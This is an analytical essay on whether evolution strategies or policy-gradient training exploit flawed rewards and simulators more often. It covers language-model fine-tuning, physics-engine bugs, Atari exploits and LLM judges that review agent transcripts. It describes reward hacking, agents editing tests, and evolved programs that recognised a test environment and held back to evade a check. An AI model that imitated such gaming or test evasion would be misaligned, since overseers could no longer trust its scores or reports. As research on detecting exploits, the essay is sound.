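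The comparison with GRPO is just as uncertain, because Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" hacked but don't count the hacked runs. Their table gives a standard deviation above zero at $\beta = 0$, which requires at least two runs, so presumably at least two of the four runs were free of hacks and one or two hacked. If ES and unpenalized GRPO had the same exploit rate and one of their 12 combined runs hacked, there would be a 33 percent chance that it was a GRPO run. If two hacked, there would be a 9 percent chance that both were GRPO runs. The result suggests a real difference, but luck could easily have produced it.

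The other main weakness is that the hacking comparison covers a single task, which more seeds would not fix. That task, with two training questions and a reward that counts characters, is very different from a simulator with a physics bug or a coding environment whose tests a model can rewrite. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also compares GRPO with evolution, on its SocioHack benchmark, but its evolutionary method searches over written strategies, so the comparison does not test whether averaging over parameters prevents hacks.

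Most of the team behind the conciseness experiment works at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops ES for language models. On their conference poster, Qiu and colleagues list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. That is no reason to doubt the data, but it makes an independent replication more valuable. Replication is also valuable because different teams have already got different results on another task.

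That task is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3 percent accuracy for a small Qwen model trained with ES and at most 31.0 percent with any of their reinforcement learning methods. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got 53.0 percent on that model with the same ES code and 56.4 percent with GRPO. They suggest that differences in GRPO code, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement. If those choices can change which method is more accurate, they could also change how often GRPO hacks.

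### Does ES stay closer to the original model?

The low KL divergence of ES was part of its appeal. Qiu and colleagues infer that a model fine-tuned with ES is less likely to lose the ethical guardrails it started with. In 2026, several groups debated whether ES preserves what a model had already learned.

Abdi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tested it throughout training on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO but fell about 10 percent below its best value under ES, where it continued to fall after Countdown accuracy had stopped improving. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

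Hoy and colleagues, who found a smaller but still huge gap in distance, worked out where the movement comes from. A model has billions of parameters, and changing them in most directions hardly affects the reward. In those directions the ES update is just noise, and the noise accumulates as a random walk. The expected squared distance from the starting point $\theta_0$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N},$$

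where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $T$ the number of iterations, $d$ the number of parameters and $N$ the population size. Quadrupling the population should therefore halve the distance.

Their KL measurements show how both sides could be right, because ES can stay close to the original model on the task it is training on while drifting on others. After training on Countdown alone, the ES model had diverged from the original by 0.21 nats on Countdown, compared with 0.38 for the GRPO model, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding. But when the model went on to learn mathematics, ES shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats, and GRPO shifted them by only 0.01. The conciseness experiment measured divergence only on short questions much like the training ones, so it could have missed drift elsewhere.

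In May, the Cognizant group replied in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), arguing that "forgetting" is often a temporary drift. In one of their runs, HellaSwag accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points over 300 iterations and then recovered. Models trained with GRPO could forget too, especially when trained on logic puzzles. Even so, ES did worse in their experiments, with a median change of −2.5 points on earlier tasks compared with +0.3 for GRPO.

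A larger population helped, as the random-walk formula predicts. After training on Countdown, average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 variants and 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. Schweighofer and colleagues also found that pulling the parameters back toward their original values after each update, which takes less compute than using a larger population, reduced the drop to about 1 point with only 30 variants.

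Ba and colleagues, who have no connection to Cognizant, then disputed that large movements imply forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models, but most of the small changes had little effect, and resetting them to zero left performance on the training task largely intact. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples. On five tasks outside the training set, their ES models improved on average when given 32 attempts, while the GRPO models got worse. With a single attempt, however, GRPO had the higher average in their figures on those five tasks for all three models.

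The evidence so far suggests that ES with a small population forgets more than GRPO in some settings, and that larger populations or a pull toward the original parameters mostly prevent this. Forgetting is a different problem from exploiting, because a model gains no reward by getting worse at HellaSwag. But it weakens the inference about guardrails, because a model also learns those before fine-tuning. None of these studies tested guardrails. Schweighofer and colleagues leave safety to future work, and Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) names it as the next phase.

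The random walk could also lead directly to exploits. If a reward gives "Paris" and five meaningless letters the same score, the parameters can drift from producing the first to producing the second without lowering the reward. ES keeps changing the parameters after the reward has stopped improving, whereas GRPO largely stops. Running ES for several thousand iterations instead of 1,000, with the same population of 30, would show whether its answers stay sensible.

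## How much of the difference lies in the simulators

An optimizer can only exploit flaws that its simulator has, so even complete reporting would not show which optimizer is more prone to exploits. For example, evolutionary search and policy-gradient training might both find an exploit in 20 percent of runs in a fragile simulator and 2 percent of runs in a robust one. If 80 percent of evolutionary runs and 20 percent of policy-gradient runs used the fragile simulator, and the rest used the robust one, the overall exploit rates would be 16.4 and 5.6 percent. Evolution would seem almost three times as prone to exploits, even though the two optimizers had equal rates in each simulator.

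### How four flaws paid off

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it works out the forces and then updates velocities and positions. Euler's method, the simplest way to do this, treats velocity and force as constant during the step. For a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$, a step of length $h$ gives

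$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n .$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$, and substituting the new values gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n .$$

A real frictionless spring keeps its energy constant, but the simulated one gains some at every step, and fast movements gain far more than slow ones. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that takes about six seconds per swing ($\omega = 1$) gains about 1 percent more energy in one second, while a part that swings about three times a second ($\omega = 20$) multiplies its energy by 50 in the same time.

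Karl Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which, according to Lehman and colleagues, worked well for typical motion. His swimmers moved outside that range by twitching small body parts, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the published version of his system, a joint's strength depended on the larger of the two parts it connected, so a small part on a big body was well suited to twitching because it had a strong muscle and little mass to move. That version already used a different method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

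His jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

Nick Cheney's soft robots got free energy from collisions with the ground. The robots were made of small cells, some of which expanded and contracted like muscles. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) usually allowed up to 1,000 cells and selected for distance traveled. To save computing time, the simulator set the length of its time steps by a rule of thumb that treated robots with more cells as less stable. It therefore used short steps for robots with many cells and long steps for robots with few.

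The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back out. Simulators often model this push as a spring. If the spring's stiffness is $k$, a cell that has sunk to depth $d$ gains energy $\tfrac12kd^2$ without the robot doing any work. The depth is roughly speed times step length, so a step ten times as long can add a hundred times the energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum size and changed the formula for the time step.

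In Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking task, the flaw was the overflow described earlier, which sometimes turned enormous forces into zero. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes a score made up of penalties, with zero as the ideal. A program incurred penalties for stopping the aircraft in the wrong place and for exceeding limits on the force in the cable, the force on the aircraft and the deceleration of the pilot. These penalties should have discouraged violent braking, but a force recorded as zero exceeded no limit. (Lehman and colleagues call the flaw a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, so there was probably an integer somewhere in the calculation.)

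In the 1998 experiment, presumably after fixing the bug, Feldt evolved 80 programs in 80 runs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The programs failed 1,299 times on average, and the best failed 392 times. The near-perfect programs from the year before had depended on the bug.

All four exploits needed a flaw in the simulator, and Sims and Cheney's team each stopped theirs by changing the simulator or the rules of the task. The choice of optimizer may still have mattered. Repairing a bug stops every optimizer from using it, so these fixes don't show whether policy-gradient training would have found the same bugs.

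### Keeping the optimizer and changing the simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used one evolutionary optimizer, CMA-ES, with several versions of a simulator. Their task was a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on them to predict what would happen next, which produced a learned simulator that could replace the game. They then used CMA-ES to train a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the learned simulator.

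In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The learned simulator only approximated the real game, which has no such loophole. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

The simulator produces probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how randomly it chooses. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

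$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

A temperature of 0.1 would reduce a 10 percent chance that a monster fires to about 3 in 10 billion, and a temperature of 1.3 would raise it to about 16 percent. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 games of the real Doom level. The last column is the difference between the two average scores.

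| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had almost perfect scores in the simulator, but in the real game they did no better than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated score was less than half as high, but the real score was more than five times as high. The optimizer was the same every time, so changing one simulator setting was enough to eliminate a large gap between simulated and real scores.

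That gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters failed to fire no matter what the controller did, so it could survive without discovering any trick. Higher temperatures also made the simulated game harder, which would lower the simulated score even of a controller that exploited no bugs. The table has only one result per temperature and doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ.

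Ha and Schmidhuber think that any policy trained inside a learned simulator can end up exploiting the simulator's errors. They suggest this is one reason several earlier projects built such simulators but didn't replace the real environment with them. They also say that older systems, which trained the controller with traditional reinforcement learning, were easy to exploit because their simulators had no randomness. The argument is plausible, since a false prediction can reward an agent no matter how it learns. But their own experiments used only CMA-ES, so they don't show whether a policy-gradient agent would have exploited the simulator as much.

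In 1999 and 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system, replacing his custom physics with a commercial engine, MathEngine, and keeping most of the rest. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey had to add checks that counted the engine's warnings and stopped simulating any creature that set off too many. They tried other engines, including Havok, and concluded that all had weaknesses that evolution would almost inevitably encounter. Both worked for MathEngine at the time, so they had little incentive to exaggerate its engine's faults.

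The new engine also did not fix bad scoring rules. Some creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which even a perfect physics engine would have allowed. Unfolding moved their center of mass and earned them points for distance without sustained swimming.

Evolution has also found exploits without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The winning circuit instead used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. It scored well because the test rewarded output that looked stable over two milliseconds, as the radio signals often did. Better simulators should therefore reduce exploits of faulty physics but leave exploits of faulty scoring, like this one, largely untouched.

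### Policy gradients in an established physics engine

Policy-gradient agents find exploits in good simulators too, which should rarely happen if evolutionary exploits were mainly due to crude simulators. The best-known example is a hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained teams of hiders and seekers in MuJoCo, an established physics engine, with a policy-gradient algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. OpenAI, where most of them worked, called the simulator "high fidelity" and wrote in the same passage that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine.

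The agents found at least four exploits, and only some of them involved the engine's physics:

- Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers couldn't use them.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward.
- Seekers stood on a box, grabbed it and "surfed" to the hiders' shelter.
- Hiders picked up an object and ran away with it forever, because the play area had no edge.

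Agents could surf on boxes because the researchers had defined movement so that an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. The endless running was possible because the area had no boundary, so Baker and colleagues penalized agents that left it. Packt Hub, repeating OpenAI's list, describes the running as happening only "in rare cases", an unusual indication of how often an exploit occurred.

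Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from Jakob Foerster, involving StarCraft II. Reinforcement learning agents were supposed to command small armies, and their rewards rose as expected. But the agents had learned to run out of the zone where they had control, at which point the game's own competent AI took over and fought for them. The game was a professional product, but the exploit was in the connection between it and a layer researchers had built on top. A good engine therefore doesn't guarantee a robust environment, because researchers still have to write the actions, boundaries and rewards.

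The agents needed about 380 million games to discover surfing, whereas a typical run by Taylor and Massey involved at most 30,000 evaluations, less than a ten-thousandth as many. We can't tell from these counts whether the agents' better engine or Taylor and Massey's use of evolution explains the gap, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. For example, surfing had little point until the hiders learned to lock the ramps away from their shelter, which took around 110 million games.

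### Language models in flawed environments

For language models, the simulator may be a text game or the program that checks their answers. The GRPO-trained models described earlier exploited a faulty checker, passing it with mostly wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) instead used small grid worlds from 2017 with known flaws. In several of these worlds, the designers deliberately made the agent's reward differ from a hidden score for what they want.

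Çağatan and Zhao trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. The visible reward rose reliably, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. More precise credit for individual actions, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for varied behavior did not solve the problem.

Some models exploited flawed rewards without any training in these worlds. In one world, a shortcut leads through a hazard, and the visible reward penalizes taking it only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there, with an average visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. A boat race provides a weaker example. The same model stepped back and forth on one tile to collect the tile's reward repeatedly, but this barely counts as an exploit because it scored only 9.4 points, while a model that completed laps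 scored 24.1.

Çağatan and Zhao blame too little exploration, saying the models settle on an easy source of reward before they discover the safer behavior. In Q\*bert, by contrast, the big exploit was extremely hard to find, and wide exploration would have helped to find it. An optimizer that explores more could therefore have a higher exploit rate in one environment and a lower one in another, depending on whether the exploit or the intended behavior is easier to reach.

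### Were evolutionary simulators cruder?

Some evolutionary researchers wrote their own simulators. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims credits the software to himself alone. Researchers in the 1990s often had little choice, and Taylor and Massey suggest that the difficulty of programming realistic physics may be one reason so few people followed up his work. They list five projects from around 2000 that evolved both bodies and controllers. Two used their own physics code, and three, including Taylor and Massey's, used MathEngine.

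Later the field shared more of its tools. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) describes two simulators as well used in evolutionary robotics, the Open Dynamics Engine for rigid bodies and VoxCAD for soft ones. Cheney's study used VoxCAD, and one of VoxCAD's two creators co-wrote the study. VoxCAD was therefore home-made at first and shared later, so its flaws can't be clearly classed as those of a home-made or a shared simulator.

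The famous exploits did not all come from home-made software. Feldt used a simulator that other researchers in his department had already worked with. Physicists supplied the well-vetted energy model in which carbon atoms piled up on one point. In the video game NERO, evolved robots climbed vertical walls by wiggling, because of a little-known bug in Torque, a game engine that the team had not written. The Q\*bert bugs were in a commercial game. In these four cases and those of Sims and Cheney, only Sims clearly wrote the flawed simulator for his own experiment. The six cases are not a random sample, but they don't support the idea that home-made simulators account for most of the stories.

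A simulator's age may matter more than who wrote it. Most of the older entries in Krakovna's list come from evolutionary search and most of the newer ones from reinforcement learning, so comparing the two methods also compares older simulators with newer ones. Newer engines are probably more stable, as Taylor and Massey found with a later version of MathEngine. But modern training runs can search a simulator far more thoroughly, so they may find rare bugs that a 1990s experiment would have missed.

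### Researchers chose evolution for a reason

Simulator quality may not be a separate cause, because researchers often chose evolution for awkward problems, with bodies that could change, vague objectives or rewards that arrived late. Cheney and colleagues wanted to design soft bodies and argue that evolutionary algorithms excel at problems with competing objectives that are hard to define. Ha and Schmidhuber liked that evolution needs only the final score of a game, not a record of when the points came. If awkward problems also tend to have fragile simulators, the use of evolution will correlate with fragile simulators throughout the published record.

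Ordinary policy-gradient training differentiates only the policy, not the simulator. A collision bug or a number that rolls over to zero has no useful gradient, but the agent still receives the reward and can learn from it. The argument that evolution suits such problems because it needs no gradients therefore distinguishes it only from methods that differentiate through the simulator.

The freedom to alter bodies is a stronger argument, because a simulator has to be more reliable when bodies can change. An engineer can test a simulator thoroughly on one robot, but if the body can change, the search can reach shapes that nobody tested. Cheney's simulator might have been adequate for a robot with several hundred cells. No controller for that robot could have triggered the exploit, because only a body with a few cells produced the long time step. Changing bodies may be common in evolutionary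 research, but exploits don't require it, as the carbon, aircraft and Q\*bert cases show.

### Running a gradient method in an old simulator

The most direct way to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the simulator is to restore an old simulator with its bugs and train a policy-gradient agent in it. If the agent learned to swim by twitching in Sims's original simulator, that exploit would no longer be evidence that evolution is especially good at finding bugs. If the agent failed in many runs while evolution kept succeeding with the same amount of simulated experience, the optimizer would clearly matter. The test would need many runs because a single failure would prove very little, although a single success would prove that a gradient method can find the bug.

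For Cheney's robots, the comparison would need two versions of a policy-gradient agent. The first would control a fixed body with hundreds of cells. It could never find the exploit, but that would be because its body was fixed, not because of its algorithm. The second, more informative version would also choose the cells, by learning a probability distribution over bodies. If only the second version found the exploit, the freedom to change the body would be responsible.

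Researchers have revisited some environments with new methods, though for other purposes. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, and replaced reinforcement learning from scratch with a pretrained agent that reflects on past games and revises how it plays. The agent's strategies resembled the milestones of the 2019 study, which included building shelters and using ramps. This suggests that the environment strongly influences what agents learn, but the evidence is mostly about intended tool use, and neither study used evolution.

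Choosing only environments that evolution is famous for exploiting would also bias the comparison against evolution. If evolution and policy-gradient training each had a 30 percent chance of finding any given bug, independently of each other, evolution would score 100 percent on a list of bugs it had found, and policy-gradient training would score about 30 percent. The reverse experiment would correct for this by running evolutionary search in the original hide-and-seek environment, without the boundary penalty, to see whether the evolved agents also learn to run away with a box.

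## How much depends on researchers watching the behavior

Comparing the two optimizers in the same simulator would still mislead if researchers watched one kind of agent more closely than the other. Researchers who use evolution probably watch more, because evolved bodies are quick and interesting to look at, whereas studies of game-playing agents often report little except scores. But an implausible score can also lead researchers to suspect an exploit before anyone watches a video.

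### The somersault behind a tenfold jump

Peter Krcah first scored his jumping creatures by the greatest height that their center of gravity reached. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, this mostly produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters. Because motionless towers sometimes scored well too, he switched to the rule based on the lowest block. If $h_i(t)$ is the height of block $i$ at time $t$, and $b$ is the block that started lowest, the new score was

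$$\max_t\, h_b(t).$$

A motionless tower scores zero under this rule, so the nearly tenfold rise in scores that followed could have come from tall creatures that were very good at jumping. Krcah had to watch the creatures to discover that they were somersaulting instead.

Another measurement could have exposed the trick without a video. The quantity

$$\max_t\, \min_i\, h_i(t)$$

is the greatest height that *all* the blocks cleared at the same moment. A real jump scores well on both measures, while a somersault scores well only on the first. But Krcah would have had to anticipate somersaults to think of this check, whereas someone watching a creature doesn't need to know in advance what might go wrong.

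The size of the improvement also gave Krcah reason to look at the behavior. If the somersaults had raised scores by only 20 percent, Krcah might have taken them for slightly better jumps.

### Ten seconds of walking, half an hour of Atari

Karl Sims scored his walking creatures over ten simulated seconds, so he could watch the winner of a run in ten seconds. He had good reason to watch, since the creature's shape and movement were the result of the experiment.

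Atari agents take much longer to watch. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) notes that most recent studies let a game last up to 30 minutes. Watching one 30-minute game of each of the 57 titles in the usual benchmark would take 28.5 hours. Nobody could watch all of the training. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) equates 200 million frames of training to 38.5 days of continuous play, and the 100 billion frames used for one agent to 52.7 years.

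Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) observed in *An Atari Model Zoo* that researchers had put much less work into understanding trained agents than into raising their scores. They released trained agents for 55 games, along with software that shows many agents playing at once in a grid of videos. The team included Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who had organized the collection of evolutionary anecdotes.

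The usual summary statistics also make a strange result in one game easy to overlook. As Fan explains, researchers commonly convert each score to a human-normalized score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

and report its mean or median over all the games. In Q\*bert, random play scores about 164 and the usual human baseline is 13,455. An agent with 24,000 points therefore gets 179 percent, and one with a million gets about 7,500 percent. Going from the first score to the second would add about 129 percentage points to the mean over 57 games but would barely change the median. Some studies cap every game at 100 percent, in which case the two agents look identical.

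Chrabaszcz and colleagues, by contrast, had only eight games to examine. They compared their agents' play with that of reinforcement learning agents by eye and published a video covering all eight. Even so, a quick look could have missed the big Q\*bert bug, which occurred in only about 8 of 30 test games. The chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ randomly chosen games is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{22}{30}\right)^k,$$

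which is 27 percent for one game and 79 percent for five. Someone who picked the highest-scoring game to watch would have seen it immediately, but that shortcut doesn't work for exploits with ordinary scores.

### Did other agents find the Q\*bert bug?

Lehman and colleagues wrote that the best Q\*bert score before the evolved agent's was around 24,000. But four months before that agent appeared, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) had reported a score of 572,510. Two agents from early 2018, Ape-X in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) and the agent in *IMPALA* (2018), also scored far above 24,000.

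| Agent | How it learns | Average Q\*bert score |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | Value-based | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | Value-based | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | Value-based | 572,510 |
| Ape-X | Value-based | 302,391 |
| IMPALA, shallow network | Policy gradient | 18,901 |
| IMPALA, deep network | Policy gradient | 351,200 |
| Canonical ES, best of three runs | Evolutionary | 263,242 |

A value-based agent learns to predict future rewards and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It trains by gradient descent, but only IMPALA uses a policy gradient.

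Three of these agents averaged more than the evolved agent that used the bug. This doesn't show that they used it too, since a skilled player can also score highly by clearing one level after another. IMPALA's deep network scored 19 times as much as its shallow one on Q\*bert, but this may be because it played much better, as it also scored 31 times as much on Asteroids and 25 times as much on Space Invaders.

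The spread of the scores would be more informative than the average. The evolved agent's 30 test games had a standard deviation of 433,050, larger than their mean. If a share $p$ of games uses a bug and those games score $D$ points more than the rest, the standard deviation is about $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $p = 8/30$, $D$ is about 980,000, which fits an agent that scored either nearly a million or very little. The tables for Ape-X, IMPALA and QR-DQN give only averages, so an Ape-X score of 302,391 could mean 300,000 points in every game or a million in three games out of ten. A large spread would show which games to watch, though it wouldn't prove that an agent had used a bug.

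The score tables don't show how the agents earned their points, so these results can't be counted as exploits or as evidence that gradient-trained agents avoided the bug. The collection by Such and colleagues includes newly trained IMPALA and Ape-X agents. If Q\*bert is among its 55 games, watching the new agents play it would show whether IMPALA and Ape-X find the bug, though not what the original agents did.

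### Emulator bugs found by chance

Researchers can also overlook faults in the Atari emulator. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit on games and found that BattleZone sometimes never ended, even after 20 hours of random actions, which earned no reward. The same happened less often in Yar's Revenge. The team found these bugs by chance and thinks other games probably have them too.

In Asterix, the score of the agent trained by Toromanoff and colleagues kept climbing to a million and then collapsing to a seemingly random value. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but the emulator gave it a reward of minus one million when it reached a million points. Toromanoff and colleagues recognized the same pattern in the published Asterix results of Ape-X and Rainbow, another well-known agent. Because of this bug, a weaker agent could appear to beat a stronger one. *First return, then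 explore* (2020) reports the same bug in Montezuma's Revenge, where no earlier agent had scored enough points to trigger it.

An implausible score can also be a mistake. The best published score on Atlantis, 2,311,815, came from Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues call it almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes. The C51 paper had made the same mistake and later corrected it.

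Some exploits lower the published score, which makes them especially hard to spot in a table. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so that reward counts as only 1. Knocking pins down one at a time brings many small rewards that together count for more, and the agents trained by Toromanoff and colleagues learned to avoid strikes and spares. They exploited the clipped reward, the proxy score they were maximizing, but a reader of the score table would see only that they bowled badly. These agents were value-based, but policy-gradient training with clipped rewards creates the same incentive.

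In Bank Heist, an agent kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out, because the bonus reappeared whenever the level changed. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in four other games. Some of these loops may be poor solutions rather than exploits, but someone had to watch the agents play to find them. *First return, then explore* describes another trick that a total score would not reveal. Its agents learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance, since losing a life did not lower the score.

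### Exploits that look like good behavior

Some exploits are obvious to anyone who sees them. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used learning agents to look for faults in video games. One agent found a shortcut through a wall that lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes a wall solid. A picture of the agent's route was enough to reveal the problem. A scripted agent that followed the game's navigation system had missed it.

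Other exploits are invisible even to a careful viewer. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks to tell food from poison, and the networks made the right choices. The researchers became suspicious because the networks had almost no connections.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolved to evade a test of their replication rate. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment, whose inputs never changed, and to stop replicating there, so they would have seemed harmless to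 anyone watching the test.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

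Reinforcement learning agents can also rely on shortcuts that researchers don't notice by watching them play. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle roughly matches the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that relied on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agents seem to be playing normally. Researchers discovered the dependence when they hid the opponent or changed how it moved, and the agents played worse.

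Delfosse and colleagues applied the same idea to simplified versions of 15 games. Human scores rose on 13 of them. IMPALA held up best among the standard deep learning agents, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 games. This doesn't prove that the agents had learned exploits, since a network can also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. Someone who only wants to win ordinary Pong might be happy with an agent that watches the opponent. The study didn't include evolved agents, so it doesn't show whether evolution produces fewer invisible exploits.

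Both families of optimizer clearly produce both visible and invisible exploits. The task probably affects visibility more than the optimizer does, since a simulated body can pass through a wall and a network can pick up an accidental pattern however it was trained. Evolutionary researchers often evolve bodies, so a larger share of their exploits may be visible. The anecdote collections can't confirm this, because they include an invisible exploit only if someone investigated behavior that looked fine.

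### When a number looks wrong

Researchers didn't find every evolutionary exploit by watching the behavior. In several of Lehman and colleagues' stories, the first clue was a number or an unexpected output.

| Case | First clue | What explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping creatures | Scores nearly ten times as high | Watching the creatures |
| Program repair with deleted target files | Many perfect scores all at once | Reading the programs |
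| Aircraft brakes | Near-perfect solutions almost immediately | Finding an error in the force calculation |
| Ofria's organisms | Replication rates that rose when they should have stayed level | Noticing that the test inputs never changed |
| Robot arm with a dead motor | A search that took five times as long as before | Watching the arm |
| Signal-routing program | Too few rules to do the job | Testing every possible case |

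In the last example, Babak Hodjat's team wrongly suspected an exploit. The tiny program gave the right answer in every case and had saved space by relying on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Researchers therefore need to investigate a suspicious result before counting it as an exploit.

These cases weaken the argument that evolutionary algorithms have a reputation for exploiting bugs because researchers watch the behavior. Reinforcement learning researchers also see scores, and a huge one should make them suspect a bug. Watching should matter most for exploits with believable scores, such as a gait that is slightly faster because a foot sinks into the floor.

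Still, researchers react differently to the same number depending on what they expect. Robert Feldt distrusted his near-perfect aircraft brakes because he thought the problem was hard. A team trying to break an Atari record has less reason to distrust a record score. Evolutionary researchers can also be too trusting. When Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, they were delighted with the high scores. They didn't learn that the rocks were in impossible, chaotic piles until an expert in seismic data looked at the layouts.

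### From videos to transcripts

By 2025 and 2026, much of the research on exploits concerned language models, whose behavior is recorded as text, which is easier to search than video. An agent that repairs software leaves a transcript of its commands and their results, so a developer can check whether it edited the tests. Developers can also have a second language model read every transcript and flag the suspicious ones.

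Using a judge to check every transcript could greatly increase the number of known exploits without any change in behavior. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 transcripts contain an exploit. A researcher who reads a random 200 will find about two. A judge that catches 90 percent of the exploits will find 90. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest transcripts, it will raise 198 false alarms, and fewer than a third of the flagged transcripts will contain a real exploit. Someone who reported the share of transcripts flagged as the exploit rate would get 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

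Judges can miss exploits too. The small language model that learned to answer "1" without showing its working left an innocent-looking transcript, and a judge would have had to solve the problem to notice that the answer was wrong.

Automated judges aren't inherently better at catching exploits from one kind of optimizer than the other. The evolutionary system AlphaEvolve produces programs, which a judge can read as easily as the output of a model trained with policy gradients. But most of the older reports of evolutionary exploits predate such judges, so the two kinds of optimizer haven't had the same chance of having their exploits detected.

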